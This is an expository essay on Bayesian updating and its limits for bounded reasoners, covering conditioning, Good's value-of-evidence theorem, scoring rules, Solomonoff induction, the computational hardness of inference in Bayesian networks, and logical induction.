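# Whether bounded learned judgement can approximate ideal Bayesian updating on all available evidence

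## The ideal reasoner and what it asks for

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising degrees of belief as evidence comes in. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an English minister whose essay on the subject was published in 1763, and is now used in statistics, philosophy, economics and cognitive science. According to an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people use it to evaluate how an idealised agent would reason, to guide their own investigations, and to describe how a mind or machine actually reaches its conclusions. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, for example, used Bayesian methods to guide their work against the German Enigma code.

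In its most demanding form, the rule defines an ideal reasoner who has an opinion on every hypothesis, revises all these opinions on all the available evidence, knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and has unlimited computing power. People and computers are bounded reasoners, with limited time, memory and data, and they consider few of the hypotheses that might be true. Much of what they conclude comes from learned judgement, a response that training or experience has fitted to a kind of evidence. A radiologist, for example, looks at a scan and thinks "probably benign" without calculating a probability. Researchers often describe such judgement as an approximation to the ideal update, but what that means depends on what the ideal update is.

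### Conditioning on a test result

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Suppose that 1% of a population has a medical condition, and that a test for it comes out positive for 90% of the people who have the condition (its sensitivity) and 9% of the people who don't (its false-positive rate). A doctor tests someone from this population and gets a positive result. The doctor's credence that the patient had the condition was 0.01 before the test. This is called the prior, and the credence after the test is called the posterior. To calculate the posterior from the prior, the doctor needs two likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. In this case, the probability of a positive result is 0.90 if the patient has the condition and 0.09 if not.

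Conditioning means replacing each credence with the old credence conditional on what one has learned. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence, the new credence in H is P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E). Bayes' rule follows from this definition and is easiest to use in odds form:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. In the example the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the ratio is 0.90/0.09, or 10, so the posterior odds are 10 to 99 and the credence is 10/109, about 9%. Counting people gives the same answer. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the condition, and 90 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 without it, 891 test positive. So 90 of the 981 people who test positive have the condition, which is about 9%. Someone who concludes from the positive result that the patient probably has the condition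 has neglected how rare it is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

The doctor then runs a second, equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first test's. Its result multiplies the odds again, by 10 if positive and by 0.10/0.91 (about 0.11) if negative.

| Evidence taken into account | Odds | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 99 | 1.0% |
| First test positive | 10 : 99 | 9.2% |
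| First positive, second negative | 1.1 : 99 | 1.1% |
| Both positive | 100 : 99 | 50.3% |

If the second test were only a rereading of the same contaminated blood sample, it would not be independent of the first, and a second positive might add nothing. A doctor who multiplied by 10 again would then be badly overconfident.

Conditioning also assumes that the doctor is certain what the result was. Observations often leave some doubt, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out. If the first test's strip is smudged and the doctor is only 80% sure it reads positive, the new credence is a weighted average of 0.8 times the posterior for a positive result plus 0.2 times the posterior for a negative one, or about 7%. Ordinary conditioning is the special case where one result has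 a weight of 1.

All of this assumes coherent credences, meaning credences that obey the axioms of probability. The traditional argument for coherence is about betting. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an agent has credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. The agent will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will win, so the agent pays $105 to receive $100. The argument has known weak points. For example, a person who hates gambling may be very confident and still refuse to bet. Another argument for coherence is based on accuracy and doesn't involve bets.

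### All of the evidence

Suppose both positive results are in the patient's file, and the doctor reads only the first. The doctor's credence of 9% is right given that result alone, but the right credence given both is 50%. The doctor would be wrong to act on 9%, because the second result was available.

Rudolf Carnap, who developed a theory of probability as a logical relation between evidence and hypothesis, responded to this difficulty in 1950 with what he called the requirement of total evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, this requirement, which Carnap placed in the methodology of induction, is that a scientist's credences should result from updating on the total relevant evidence available at the time. Schurz's *The requirement of total evidence* gives the modern version, which is that people should condition their degrees of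 belief on their total evidence.

Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, illustrates the problem with a man named Jones. People between fifty and sixty have some probability of living another fifteen years, and people between fifty-five and sixty-five have a lower one. Jones belongs to both groups, so two arguments of the same form give different probabilities that he will live that long. Carnap's remedy is to combine the facts and use the probability for people between fifty-five and sixty.

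Suppes was suspicious of this. Weather forecasters issue probabilities without listing the evidence behind them, and people catching a ball or climbing stairs make estimates that nobody could write out as a calculation from stated evidence. If Jones is a friend, it may be impossible to lay out what one knows about him. Suppes preferred to say that each number belongs to a different probability function, conditioned on a different fact, which removes the contradiction without an extra principle. But the doctor with two results in the file still has to act on one number or the other. Suppes's examples also count more against listing the evidence explicitly than against using it, since the catcher's hand moves to the right place because a lot of evidence has had its effect, listed or not.

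### Why more evidence is worth having

A. J. Ayer had asked in 1957 what could justify preferring the better-informed number. If probability is a logical relation, then a horse's chance of winning relative to a single fact about its jockey is simply true, and so is its chance relative to everything known about the race. I. J. Good answered in a three-page note in 1967, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs. Good's theorem is about decisions: a coherent reasoner who can get evidence free of charge never lowers its expected utility by getting it before it chooses. (Utility is a number for how much the reasoner wants an outcome. Expected utility is the average over outcomes, with the reasoner's credences as weights.)

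The proof is short. Let a stand for the available acts, h for the hypotheses, e for the possible results of the observation, and U(a, h) for the utility of act a if h is true. A reasoner who chooses without looking has to settle on one act whatever the result would have been, and can expect at best

max over a of [ Σ_e Σ_h P(h and e) U(a, h) ].

A reasoner who looks first picks the act that is best by the posterior, P(h | e), after each result. The chance of each result is P(e), and P(e) times P(h | e) is P(h and e), so this reasoner can expect

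Σ_e ( max over a of [ Σ_h P(h and e) U(a, h) ] ).

The second quantity cannot be smaller than the first, because the reasoner who looks can still choose the same act after every result. It is larger unless a single act is best, or tied for best, whatever the result. Ahmed and Salow compare this to setting taxes in *Don't Look Now*. A government that wants the highest total income and can tailor the tax regime to each state will do at least as well as one that must impose a single regime on the whole country.

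In the medical example, suppose treatment is worth 4 units to a patient who has the condition and −1 unit, because of side effects, to a patient who does not, while doing nothing is worth 0. Treatment is then better than doing nothing only if the doctor's credence that the patient has the condition is above 20%. After one positive test, the doctor's best choice without further testing is to do nothing, which has an expected utility of 0. If the doctor orders the second test and treats only if it is positive, the expected utility is about 0.25. The second test is therefore worth about 0.25 units, and the doctor should give up no more than that to get it.

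Good argued that consulting one's own records is itself an observation, so his justification for gathering new evidence extends to evidence one already has, which is the subject of Carnap's requirement. The doctor who opens the file to see the second result is in the same position as the doctor who orders the test, and the theorem applies if opening the file takes almost no time or effort.

Others found the result before Good. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in an unpublished note in the 1920s, Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved a form of the theorem in 1954.

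The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The evidence is costless. Ahmed and Salow count money, time and lost opportunities as costs. For a bounded reasoner the effort of working out what the evidence implies belongs on the list as well.
- The reasoner will condition correctly and then take the best act, and knows this in advance. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to insert a "mindworm" that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes. He would do better not to look.
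- The reasoner trusts its likelihoods. The expected gain is a gain by the reasoner's own probabilities, and the proof does not require those to match how often the test really errs.
- Looking does not change what one is looking at. Skyrms recalls the Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and lights it to make sure.

The third assumption can fail without the doctor noticing. If the second test's false positive rate is really 50% but the doctor still believes it is 9%, testing first has a true expected utility of about −0.12, which is worse than not testing. Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only expected utility. The second test may come out negative for a patient who is ill, and that patient would have been at least as well off without it.

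### No predictable change of mind

A coherent reasoner cannot expect new evidence to move its credence in a particular direction. Before the doctor runs the second test, the chance of a positive result is about 16.4%, which would take the credence to 50.3%, and the chance of a negative one is about 83.6%, which would take it to 1.1%. The weighted average of the two posteriors is 9.2%, exactly where the doctor already stands. In general,

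Σ_e P(e) P(h | e) = Σ_e P(h and e) = P(h).

A reasoner's expected posterior equals its prior. It can be nearly sure that its credence will fall a little, as the doctor is here, provided that a small chance of a large rise balances the likely fall. But if someone expects on average to be more convinced tomorrow, they ought to be more convinced today. This rule is a useful check on real forecasters because we can apply it without knowing the right answer. If a forecaster's credences repeatedly drift in the same direction, they did not come from conditioning with trustworthy likelihoods.

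Skyrms uses this equality to extend Good's theorem to evidence that doesn't arrive as a statement. The reasoner only has to regard the coming change as learning, meaning that if it supposes its credence tomorrow will be 0.7, its credence today on that supposition is 0.7. The value of the best act, plotted against credence, never bends downward. In the example, it is flat at 0 up to a credence of 20% and then climbs in a straight line. Spreading credence out around an unchanged average can therefore raise the expected value but never lower it. This holds whether the change comes from a laboratory report, a glance, or an hour's thought.

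### Scoring credences

Judging how good a credence was requires a scoring rule, which measures how far the credence was from the truth. Two scoring rules are standard, and in the forms given here, lower scores are better.

The Brier score is the squared difference between a credence and the truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A doctor with credence 0.09 that the patient has the condition scores about 0.83 if the patient has it and about 0.01 if not.

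The log score is a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the credence a reasoner gave to what turned out to be true, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The same doctor scores about 3.5 bits if the patient has the condition and 0.14 if not. The penalty is infinite if the reasoner gave a credence of 0 to something true.

Both rules are proper, which means that a reasoner minimises its expected score by reporting the credence it actually has. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the correct credence is p and one reports q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², and the second term vanishes only when q = p. For the log score, the corresponding extra penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected extra log score one pays for using distribution Q when P is correct:

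D(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

If someone commits the base-rate fallacy and reports 90% where 9% is correct, the divergence is about 2.6 bits. The divergence is not symmetrical. Rounding a correct 1.1% down to zero makes it infinite, since the patient may turn out to be ill, while reporting 1.1% when zero is correct makes it less than a fiftieth of a bit. The Brier score penalizes both errors equally, by about 0.0001.

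The Brier score lets us argue for coherence on grounds of accuracy. If the earlier agent, with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, changes these to 0.725 and 0.275, which sum to 1, the total Brier score falls from 0.1525 to 0.15125 if the claim is true, and from 1.0525 to 1.05125 if it is false. For any incoherent assignment, some coherent one is likewise more accurate whether the claim is true or false. Good's theorem also applies when the act is choosing a credence and the utility is accuracy. The second test lowers the doctor's expected Brier score from 0.083 to 0.050. So a coherent reasoner has a reason to want free evidence even when no decision depends on it.

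### Conditioning on everything

The doctor began with two hypotheses and a prior taken from population statistics. A reasoner that is to condition on everything observable needs a prior over every hypothesis about everything observable. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed one. Write all observations so far as a single string of bits, x. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and let

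M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summing over the programs p whose output begins with x.

M(x) is the probability that the machine's output would begin with x if its program were chosen by coin flips. Given x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). Shorter programs get more weight, so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits of program than its rival starts at odds of 1 to 1,024 relative to that rival. It would take slightly more than three results as strong as the positive medical test to make the two equally probable.

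*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents Solomonoff induction as the completion of the Bayesian framework, with all computable probability distributions as the hypotheses. It defends this choice of hypotheses by arguing that every known physical system is computable, so the class includes essentially any natural environment we could conceive of.

If the true process is in the class, the guarantee is strong. The mixture gives any sequence at least w times the probability that the true process gives it, where w is the true process's prior weight. The mixture's total log loss can therefore exceed that of the true process by at most log(1/w), however long the sequence runs. For a process with a 500-bit program and a prior weight of 2^-500, that is 500 bits over the entire future. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contains a similar result for prediction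 errors. It also contains a less favourable result about Solomonoff's predictor. On a perfectly regular sequence, the probability it gives to a wrong next symbol falls to zero, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero.

Solomonoff's prior is incomputable. Calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs eventually print x, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will do so. Running more programs for longer gives a total that rises towards M(x), but one can never tell how far there is to go. The prior also depends on the choice of universal machine, which determines which programs are short. Defenders answer that priors from different machines converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), these answers conflict, because the computable approximations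 lose the guarantee of convergence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, goes further and holds that no prior is universal, because a prior expresses inductive assumptions, which have no absolute justification. This seems right, and it means that even a reasoner with unlimited computing power can give an answer that is ideal only relative to its starting assumptions.

### What the ideal leaves out, and two questions about it

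The ideal reasoner depends on three large idealisations. Its hypotheses always include the true one. It is logically omniscient, because coherence requires credence 1 in every logical truth, including theorems that nobody has proved. And it has unlimited computation, so it updates all its credences at once and forgets nothing.

In one episode from physics, the first two requirements failed together. In 1915 Einstein found that his new theory of general relativity entailed a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not. Astronomers had known about the drift for more than fifty years. Einstein rightly became more confident in his theory without observing anything new, but textbook conditioning changes confidence only in response to new evidence. An ideal reasoner would have had general relativity on its list of hypotheses from the beginning and would have known at once what followed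 from it. Einstein needed years of work to formulate the theory and derive its consequences.

*Why Ideal Epistemology?* (Carr 2022) argues that ideal norms can matter even if nobody can meet them. In Carr's view, these norms apply to actual people, who fail to meet them, and everyday standards use the same ranking of better and worse states of belief while holding some human limits fixed. Carr compares this to returning a library book. Kerry ought to return it by six o'clock, but given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return it tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, but the second holds more of her situation fixed. Carr also warns that getting closer to the ideal may not always be an improvement.

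In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad treats a reasoner's limits as central to rationality. Nobody thinks a person is irrational for failing to lift a five-ton boulder, or for taking the train from Oxford to London when they could have walked, and Thorstad sees no reason to treat thinking differently. Calculation takes time from other things. Thorstad leans towards the view that there is only one kind of rationality and that it takes account of these limits and demands on time, which would make the ideal reasoner a poor standard for judging anyone's conduct. The two philosophers disagree about what "rational" means, but neither position settles how close a bounded reasoner's conclusions come to the ideal ones.

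Whether a bounded reasoner reaches nearly the same answers as the ideal is therefore a separate question from whether it should try to. The first can be measured once someone has chosen a prior and a score. The second depends on the time and effort required and on what else the reasoner could be doing. A doctor who has seen a thousand positive tests and says "about one in ten" has come close to the ideal answer without attempting the calculation. But a doctor probably should not pursue the ideal by modelling every possible cause of a positive result while the patient waits.

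## Why the full update cannot be computed, even roughly

A doctor who tried to model every possible cause of a positive result would soon run out of time. Thirty conditions that a patient may or may not have can occur in about a billion combinations, and a hundred can occur in about 10^30. Conditioning means adding up the probabilities of all the combinations that fit the evidence, and each new yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations.

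Many problems have a shortcut that avoids doing the sum that way. In the 1990s, computer scientists proved that if P is not equal to NP, no shortcut works for all problems, even when a rough answer is enough. Almost everyone in the field accepts that P is not equal to NP, but nobody has proved it.

### Bayesian networks

The proofs concern Bayesian networks (also known as belief networks), which are a compact way of writing down a large set of credences. A network has a node for each variable and arrows that run from each variable to those it directly influences, without ever forming a loop. The variables with arrows into a node are its parents. Each node comes with a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

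P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π_i P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

In the medical example, the network would have a node for the condition, with an arrow to each of the two tests. If both tests used the same blood sample, which might be contaminated, contamination would be another node with arrows to both tests, and the tests would no longer be independent given the condition.

A full probability table for thirty yes-or-no variables has about a billion entries. A Bayesian network for the same variables needs at most 240 numbers if no variable has more than three parents. But computing the posteriors from a compact network may still take a long time.

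### Exact answers

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that computing such posteriors exactly is NP-hard. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that the proof works because a network can encode a satisfiability problem. This is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula, built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", comes out true under at least one assignment of values. Take the formula F = "not (x₁ or x₂), and not x₃". It is true in exactly one of the eight possible cases, the one where all three variables are false. With three variables anyone can check all the cases, but with n variables there are 2ⁿ of them, and every known method takes exponentially long on some formulas. A fast method for satisfiability would also be a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and this is what P = NP would mean. An NP-hard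 problem is at least as hard as satisfiability. ("Fast" here means that the time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

*The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) uses this same formula to show how the encoding works. Each of x₁, x₂ and x₃ becomes a node with no parents and a probability of one half. Each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a node whose probability table is the truth table of that word. The last node is true exactly when F is true, so its probability is the number of cases in which F is true divided by 2ⁿ, which is 1/8 in this example.

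Anyone who can compute that probability exactly can also tell whether F has a solution, and even how many it has. Counting solutions is probably much harder than deciding whether one exists. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* (2022) explains that, in practice, Cooper's result means the time needed for exact inference on unrestricted networks grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case.

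### Rough answers

When there is no evidence to condition on, the probability that F is true can be estimated well by simulation. A computer can simulate the network 10,000 times, setting each variable at random according to its table, and calculate the fraction of runs in which F comes out true. That fraction will usually be within one percentage point of the right answer, however large the network is. But it won't show whether F has a solution, because a probability of 2^-100 will almost certainly produce no hits in 10,000 runs, just as a probability of zero would.

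Conditioning makes such tiny differences large. Add to the network an event C that has nothing to do with F and has a probability of 0.001. Then suppose the reasoner learns only that "F or C" is true, and wants to know how likely C is. Since C entails "F or C",

P(C | F or C) = P(C) / P(F or C).

If F has no solution, C must have happened, so the credence in C should be 1. If F holds in one case out of eight, P(F or C) is 0.125 + 0.001 − 0.000125, or about 0.126, and the credence in C should be 0.001/0.126, or about 0.008. Anyone who can tell whether the credence is closer to 0 or to 1 can therefore tell whether F has a solution.

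The trick works for formulas of any size. With n variables, a formula that has a solution is true with probability at least 2^-n. If C has probability 2^-2n, the credence in C is at most 2^-n when there is a solution and still exactly 1 when there is none. The number 2^-2n takes only about 2n binary digits to write down, so the network stays compact.

*Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* (Dagum and Luby, 1993) shows that, unless P = NP, no fast method for Bayesian networks in general can guarantee an estimate of a probability within any fixed error smaller than 0.5. This is the worst possible result, because always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5 without any computation. According to Kwisthout, the proof needs only one observed variable and at most three parents per node.

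Asking for an answer within some percentage of the right one does not help, because small probabilities make that even harder. Huggins explains that randomised methods that may occasionally fail face the same limit, unless another widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. The limit also applies to learned judgement. A doctor whose trained intuition was within 0.49 of the correct probability on every question of this kind would have a fast way of solving satisfiability problems.

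The simplest way to estimate a posterior is to run the network many times and keep only the runs that agree with the evidence. The less probable the evidence was beforehand, the more runs this takes. If F has 100 variables and one solution, F comes out true about once in 10^30 runs. Any detailed body of evidence is also improbable. A hundred independent observations that could each equally easily have gone either way had a joint probability of 2^-100. This method is therefore impractical when the reasoner has a lot of evidence, although low probability alone doesn't make a problem hard. A doctor can combine a hundred independent tests for one condition by multiplying a hundred likelihood ratios.

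### The best explanation

Perhaps a reasoner can do without probabilities and just look for the best explanation. A doctor often wants to know which combination of conditions best accounts for the symptoms, and many models in cognitive science assume that people do something similar when they interpret a scene or another person's behaviour. Computer scientists call this the most probable explanation, meaning the assignment of values to the hypotheses with the highest probability given the evidence.

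Shimony (1994), in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*, proved that finding the most probable explanation of the evidence is also NP-hard, even in networks with short descriptions and under various restrictions on their shape. The earlier example shows why. Given that "F or C" is true, the most probable explanation is that x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all false and C did not happen, which has a posterior probability of about 99.2%. Finding this explanation means finding the solution of F. Every other explanation that fits the evidence is 999 times less probable, so even a method guaranteed only to find an explanation at least half as probable as the best one would have to find the solution.

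Abdelbar and Hedetniemi proved in 1998 that finding an explanation of close to maximal probability is NP-hard in general. Shimony had already shown that finding an explanation whose probability exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard for any threshold between 0 and 1. The worst case therefore remains NP-hard even if a reasoner lowers its threshold from 90% to 1%.

### What makes the problem easier

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximation does not by itself make Bayesian inference feasible. Cognitive scientists who describe the mind as Bayesian usually know that exact inference is intractable, and reply that the mind approximates it. Kwisthout and colleagues agree that minds probably use many quick and inexact methods, but hardness results for approximation show that an inexact method is not necessarily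 a feasible one. They accept that approximate algorithms can run quickly and give good answers on a laptop, but only on some of the inputs that the model covers. On those inputs, they argue, something other than the approximation makes the problem easy, and modellers should find out what it is and make it part of the model.

One such feature is the network's treewidth, a measure of how far its shape is from a tree, where only one path connects any two nodes. If the treewidth is small, a reasoner can divide the network into parts that affect one another through only a few variables, summarise each part in a small table, and pass the tables from part to part. The tables grow exponentially with the treewidth, but for a given treewidth the total work grows only in proportion to the number of parts. For yes-or-no variables, a treewidth of 3 means tables of about 16 entries, while a treewidth of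 40 means about two trillion. A single disease with a hundred independent symptoms forms a tree. A network of many diseases with overlapping symptoms can have a large treewidth, even if no symptom has more than three possible causes. The method gives an exact answer, but it is practical only when the treewidth is small and each variable has few possible values.

Noise also helps. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) gives a randomised method that is provably fast on networks without extreme conditional probabilities. Huggins explains this condition as a limit on the ratio between the highest and lowest probability of each value of each variable as its parents vary. For the medical test the ratio is at most 10. For a node that represents "and" it is infinite, since the node's probability is 1 in one case and 0 in the others, so the limit keeps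 logical formulas out of the network. A rare disease does not break the limit, because the ratio measures how much a probability changes, not how small it is.

Kwisthout adds to this result the condition that the number of observed variables must be small. Without it, approximation is NP-hard again, even when every ratio is close to 1. The likely reason is that many noisy observations together can have much the same effect as a certain one. For example, ten independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, shift the odds by a factor of ten billion. This condition is a problem for approximating the ideal of the last section, because the ideal reasoner conditions on everything it can observe.

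| What is limited | What a fast method can then guarantee |
|---|---|
| No evidence to condition on | An estimate within a fixed distance of the answer |
| Evidence that was fairly probable beforehand | An estimate within a fixed distance of the answer |
| Treewidth, and the number of values per variable | The exact answer |
| Extreme probabilities, and the number of observations | An estimate within a fixed percentage of the answer |

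### Do minds meet the worst cases?

The textbook chapter *9.4 Probabilistic Inference* points out that these hardness results all concern worst cases, and that real problems often have structure that one can exploit. A method could fail on a few contrived formulas and still be accurate on every case a doctor sees. The results also concern how the computation grows with the size of the network, so small networks can still be easy. A network of twenty yes-or-no variables has about a million combinations, whose probabilities a computer can add up in a moment.

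This is a good reply for particular tasks. Judging where a sound came from may well involve a small, noisy, tree-like network, but the objection is answered only once someone shows that it does. The claim that the mind approximates Bayesian inference can't be true in general, but it could be true if restricted to problems of low treewidth. The restricted claim also predicts where people will fail.

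The reply gets weaker as the range of evidence and hypotheses gets wider, because strict rules are common in everyday problems. A detective may know that exactly one of five witnesses is lying, and a clerk may have to fit forty meetings into a week. In networks that represent such problems, many of the probabilities are 0 or 1. A reasoner that conditions on all available evidence has to handle these problems, the easier ones, and the ways they affect each other. The worst-case results therefore allow good approximations to many particular updates, but not a fast method that is reliably close on all of them.

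### Knowing what follows from what one knows

In the example with F and C, the formula was given and whether it had a solution followed from logic alone, so no observation could have helped. The ideal reasoner would have known the answer at once, because coherence makes it logically omniscient. For example, if A entails B, the reasoner is always at least as confident of B as of A.

The clearest examples come from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had no proof until November 2026. In "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", published that month, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language for computer-checked mathematics and its library, certified a proof 17 million lines long. The proof required no new observations. It shows that the hypothesis follows from the axioms of mathematics, so a coherent reasoner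 certain of those axioms would have been certain of the hypothesis all along.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty using the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone may be unsure of the output because they didn't see the input. They then need to look, and Bayes' rule tells them what to do with what they see. Or they may know both the input and the program but not have worked out what the program will do. Bayes' rule doesn't help with this second kind, which they can only resolve by thinking. For example, when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. An ideal reasoner would never have to decide how much to raise it, because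 it would already have known Zhang's theorem.

Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 to let a reasoner learn logical facts the same way as other facts. Skipper and Bjerring's *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* describes the proposal and its difficulties. Garber's reasoner has credences only about the sentences that matter to the problem at hand. These include sentences of the form "A entails B", which it treats as simple claims that may be true or false. It can therefore be unsure of such a sentence, and condition on it after finding a derivation.

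This would explain what happened with Mercury. Suppose a physicist in 1915 has a credence of 10% in general relativity. The physicist thinks the theory is 50% likely to entail the known drift in Mercury's orbit if it is true, but only 10% likely to if it is false. After finding the derivation, the physicist multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 5, and the credence rises to about 36% without any new observation.

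The reasoner must still be coherent about "and", "or" and "not". Ellery Eells objected that even a small vocabulary contains some logical truths so complicated that it would be wrong to demand certainty about them. The hardness results strengthen this objection. A formula has no solution exactly when its negation is a logical truth, so a reasoner that is certain of all such truths, and of no other formulas, has solved every satisfiability problem in its vocabulary.

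Ian Hacking had gone much further in 1967. He counted a claim as possible for a person if the person doesn't know it to be false, and required coherence only over what is possible in that sense. Someone who hasn't noticed that A entails B is therefore allowed to be more confident of A than of B. But he set no minimum for what a person has to notice. Asked whether this excuses people from reasoning altogether, he suggested that a bookmaker who knows no more logic than they do could still take their money. Eells replied that such a bookmaker can't exploit an incoherence that neither side has seen, so on Hacking's view anyone unaware of being incoherent counts as rational, however obvious the mistake.

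Skipper and Bjerring show that requiring people to accept even just the obvious consequences of their beliefs commits them to the remote ones too. Any proof, however long, can be broken down into obvious steps, so someone who accepts every obvious consequence of what they accept will eventually accept the conclusion of a proof of 17 million lines. Skipper and Bjerring therefore ask what a reasoner could come to believe within n steps of inference, rather than what it must believe at a given moment. Getting from "(A and B) and (A and B)" to "A", for example, takes two steps, so it is within reach when n is 2 but not when n is 1. The published version of *Bayesianism for Non-ideal Agents* includes a proof that if B can be reached from A in n steps, a reasoner with credence x in A can raise its credence in B to at least x by some course of reasoning of at most n steps.

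This is a believable model of deduction that assumes neither omniscience nor complete ignorance. It is less useful to a reasoner who is still several million steps short of a proof, because it allows almost any credence until the reasoning is done. A mathematician can't use it to decide whether 50% or 95% was the better credence in the Riemann hypothesis in 2020.

Others have limited the reasoner differently, by requiring that a computer could calculate its credences. *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) argues that this gives a more realistic model of Bayesian reasoners. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (Lopez-Wild, 2026) also defends the approach, and proves within it that there are no computable finitely additive probability measures. Computability is still a generous limit, because a calculation can be computable even if it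 would take longer than the age of the universe.

### Credences as prices

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced, is an attempt to say what a reasoner should think about a mathematical claim before anyone has proved it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which summarises the work, calls it a partial solution. It weakens the traditional betting argument for coherence, which says a reasoner is irrational if any bookmaker could take its money for certain. A bookmaker who knows a theorem that the reasoner doesn't know can always do this, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. Logical induction requires the reasoner to be safe only against bookmakers whose own time for thinking is limited.

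The set-up has four parts.

- Prices. Every sentence of a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credence in the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. It publishes new prices every day.
- Proofs. A slow, mechanical process adds to a list of theorems. On day n the list might contain everything that has a proof of at most n characters.
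- Traders. A trader is a program that reads the day's number and produces a strategy for buying and selling shares, which can depend on all the prices so far. The time it may take grows only as a power of the number of days.
- Exploitation. Each day, one values a trader's holdings in every way that is consistent with the theorems on the list. The trader exploits the market if its losses never go beyond some fixed amount under any of these valuations, while its possible gains grow without limit.

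Suppose the reasoner always charges 50 cents for "1 + 1 = 2", and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader is never more than $50 down. From then on, each share is worth a dollar, so the trader makes 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit from sentences that never get a proof. If the list contains "A or B", but neither A nor B can be proved, then ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10, because at least one of A and B must be true.

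A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no trading program of limited speed can exploit. Its prices can be incoherent on any particular day, as long as it doesn't repeat the same kind of mistake so often that such a program could make unlimited profit from it.

Traders' orders must also change smoothly as prices change, because otherwise some sentences would have no workable price. One example is a sentence that is true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader should buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above. If traders could switch abruptly at 50 cents, they would trade at every price. Because they must switch gradually from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which they do neither.

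Garrabrant and colleagues use this to build a logical inductor. Their algorithm goes through a list of all possible traders and gives each a budget to limit its losses. It combines them into one trading firm, adding more every day and giving smaller weights to those further down the list. Then it searches for prices at which the whole firm can gain at most a tiny amount, whatever turns out to be true. If any trader on the list could exploit these prices, the firm could too, and since the firm can't, no trader can.

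### What the market learns, and when

This requirement implies that every price settles to a limit. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are coherent, with every theorem at $1 and every refutable sentence at zero. The prices are also well calibrated in the long run, by similar arguments. For example, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

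More strikingly, the market can price claims accurately before they are proved. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, nobody can prove this in general, and each new input takes vastly longer to run than the last. Running the program on the nth input proves the claim for that input, but may not finish until long after day n. Even so, from some day onwards, the market prices the nth claim close to $1 by day n. If it kept failing to, a trader could profit repeatedly by buying the underpriced shares and waiting for the proofs. This is much like what a good mathematician does after seeing a pattern hold repeatedly, and it is the best reason to think that logical induction captures part of what it means to judge an unproved claim well.

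However, these guarantees only cover the long run. A trader that makes a million dollars and then stops does not count as exploiting the market, because its gains are bounded. This means one can replace a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with random numbers and still have a logical inductor, so the definition does not restrict the prices on any given day.

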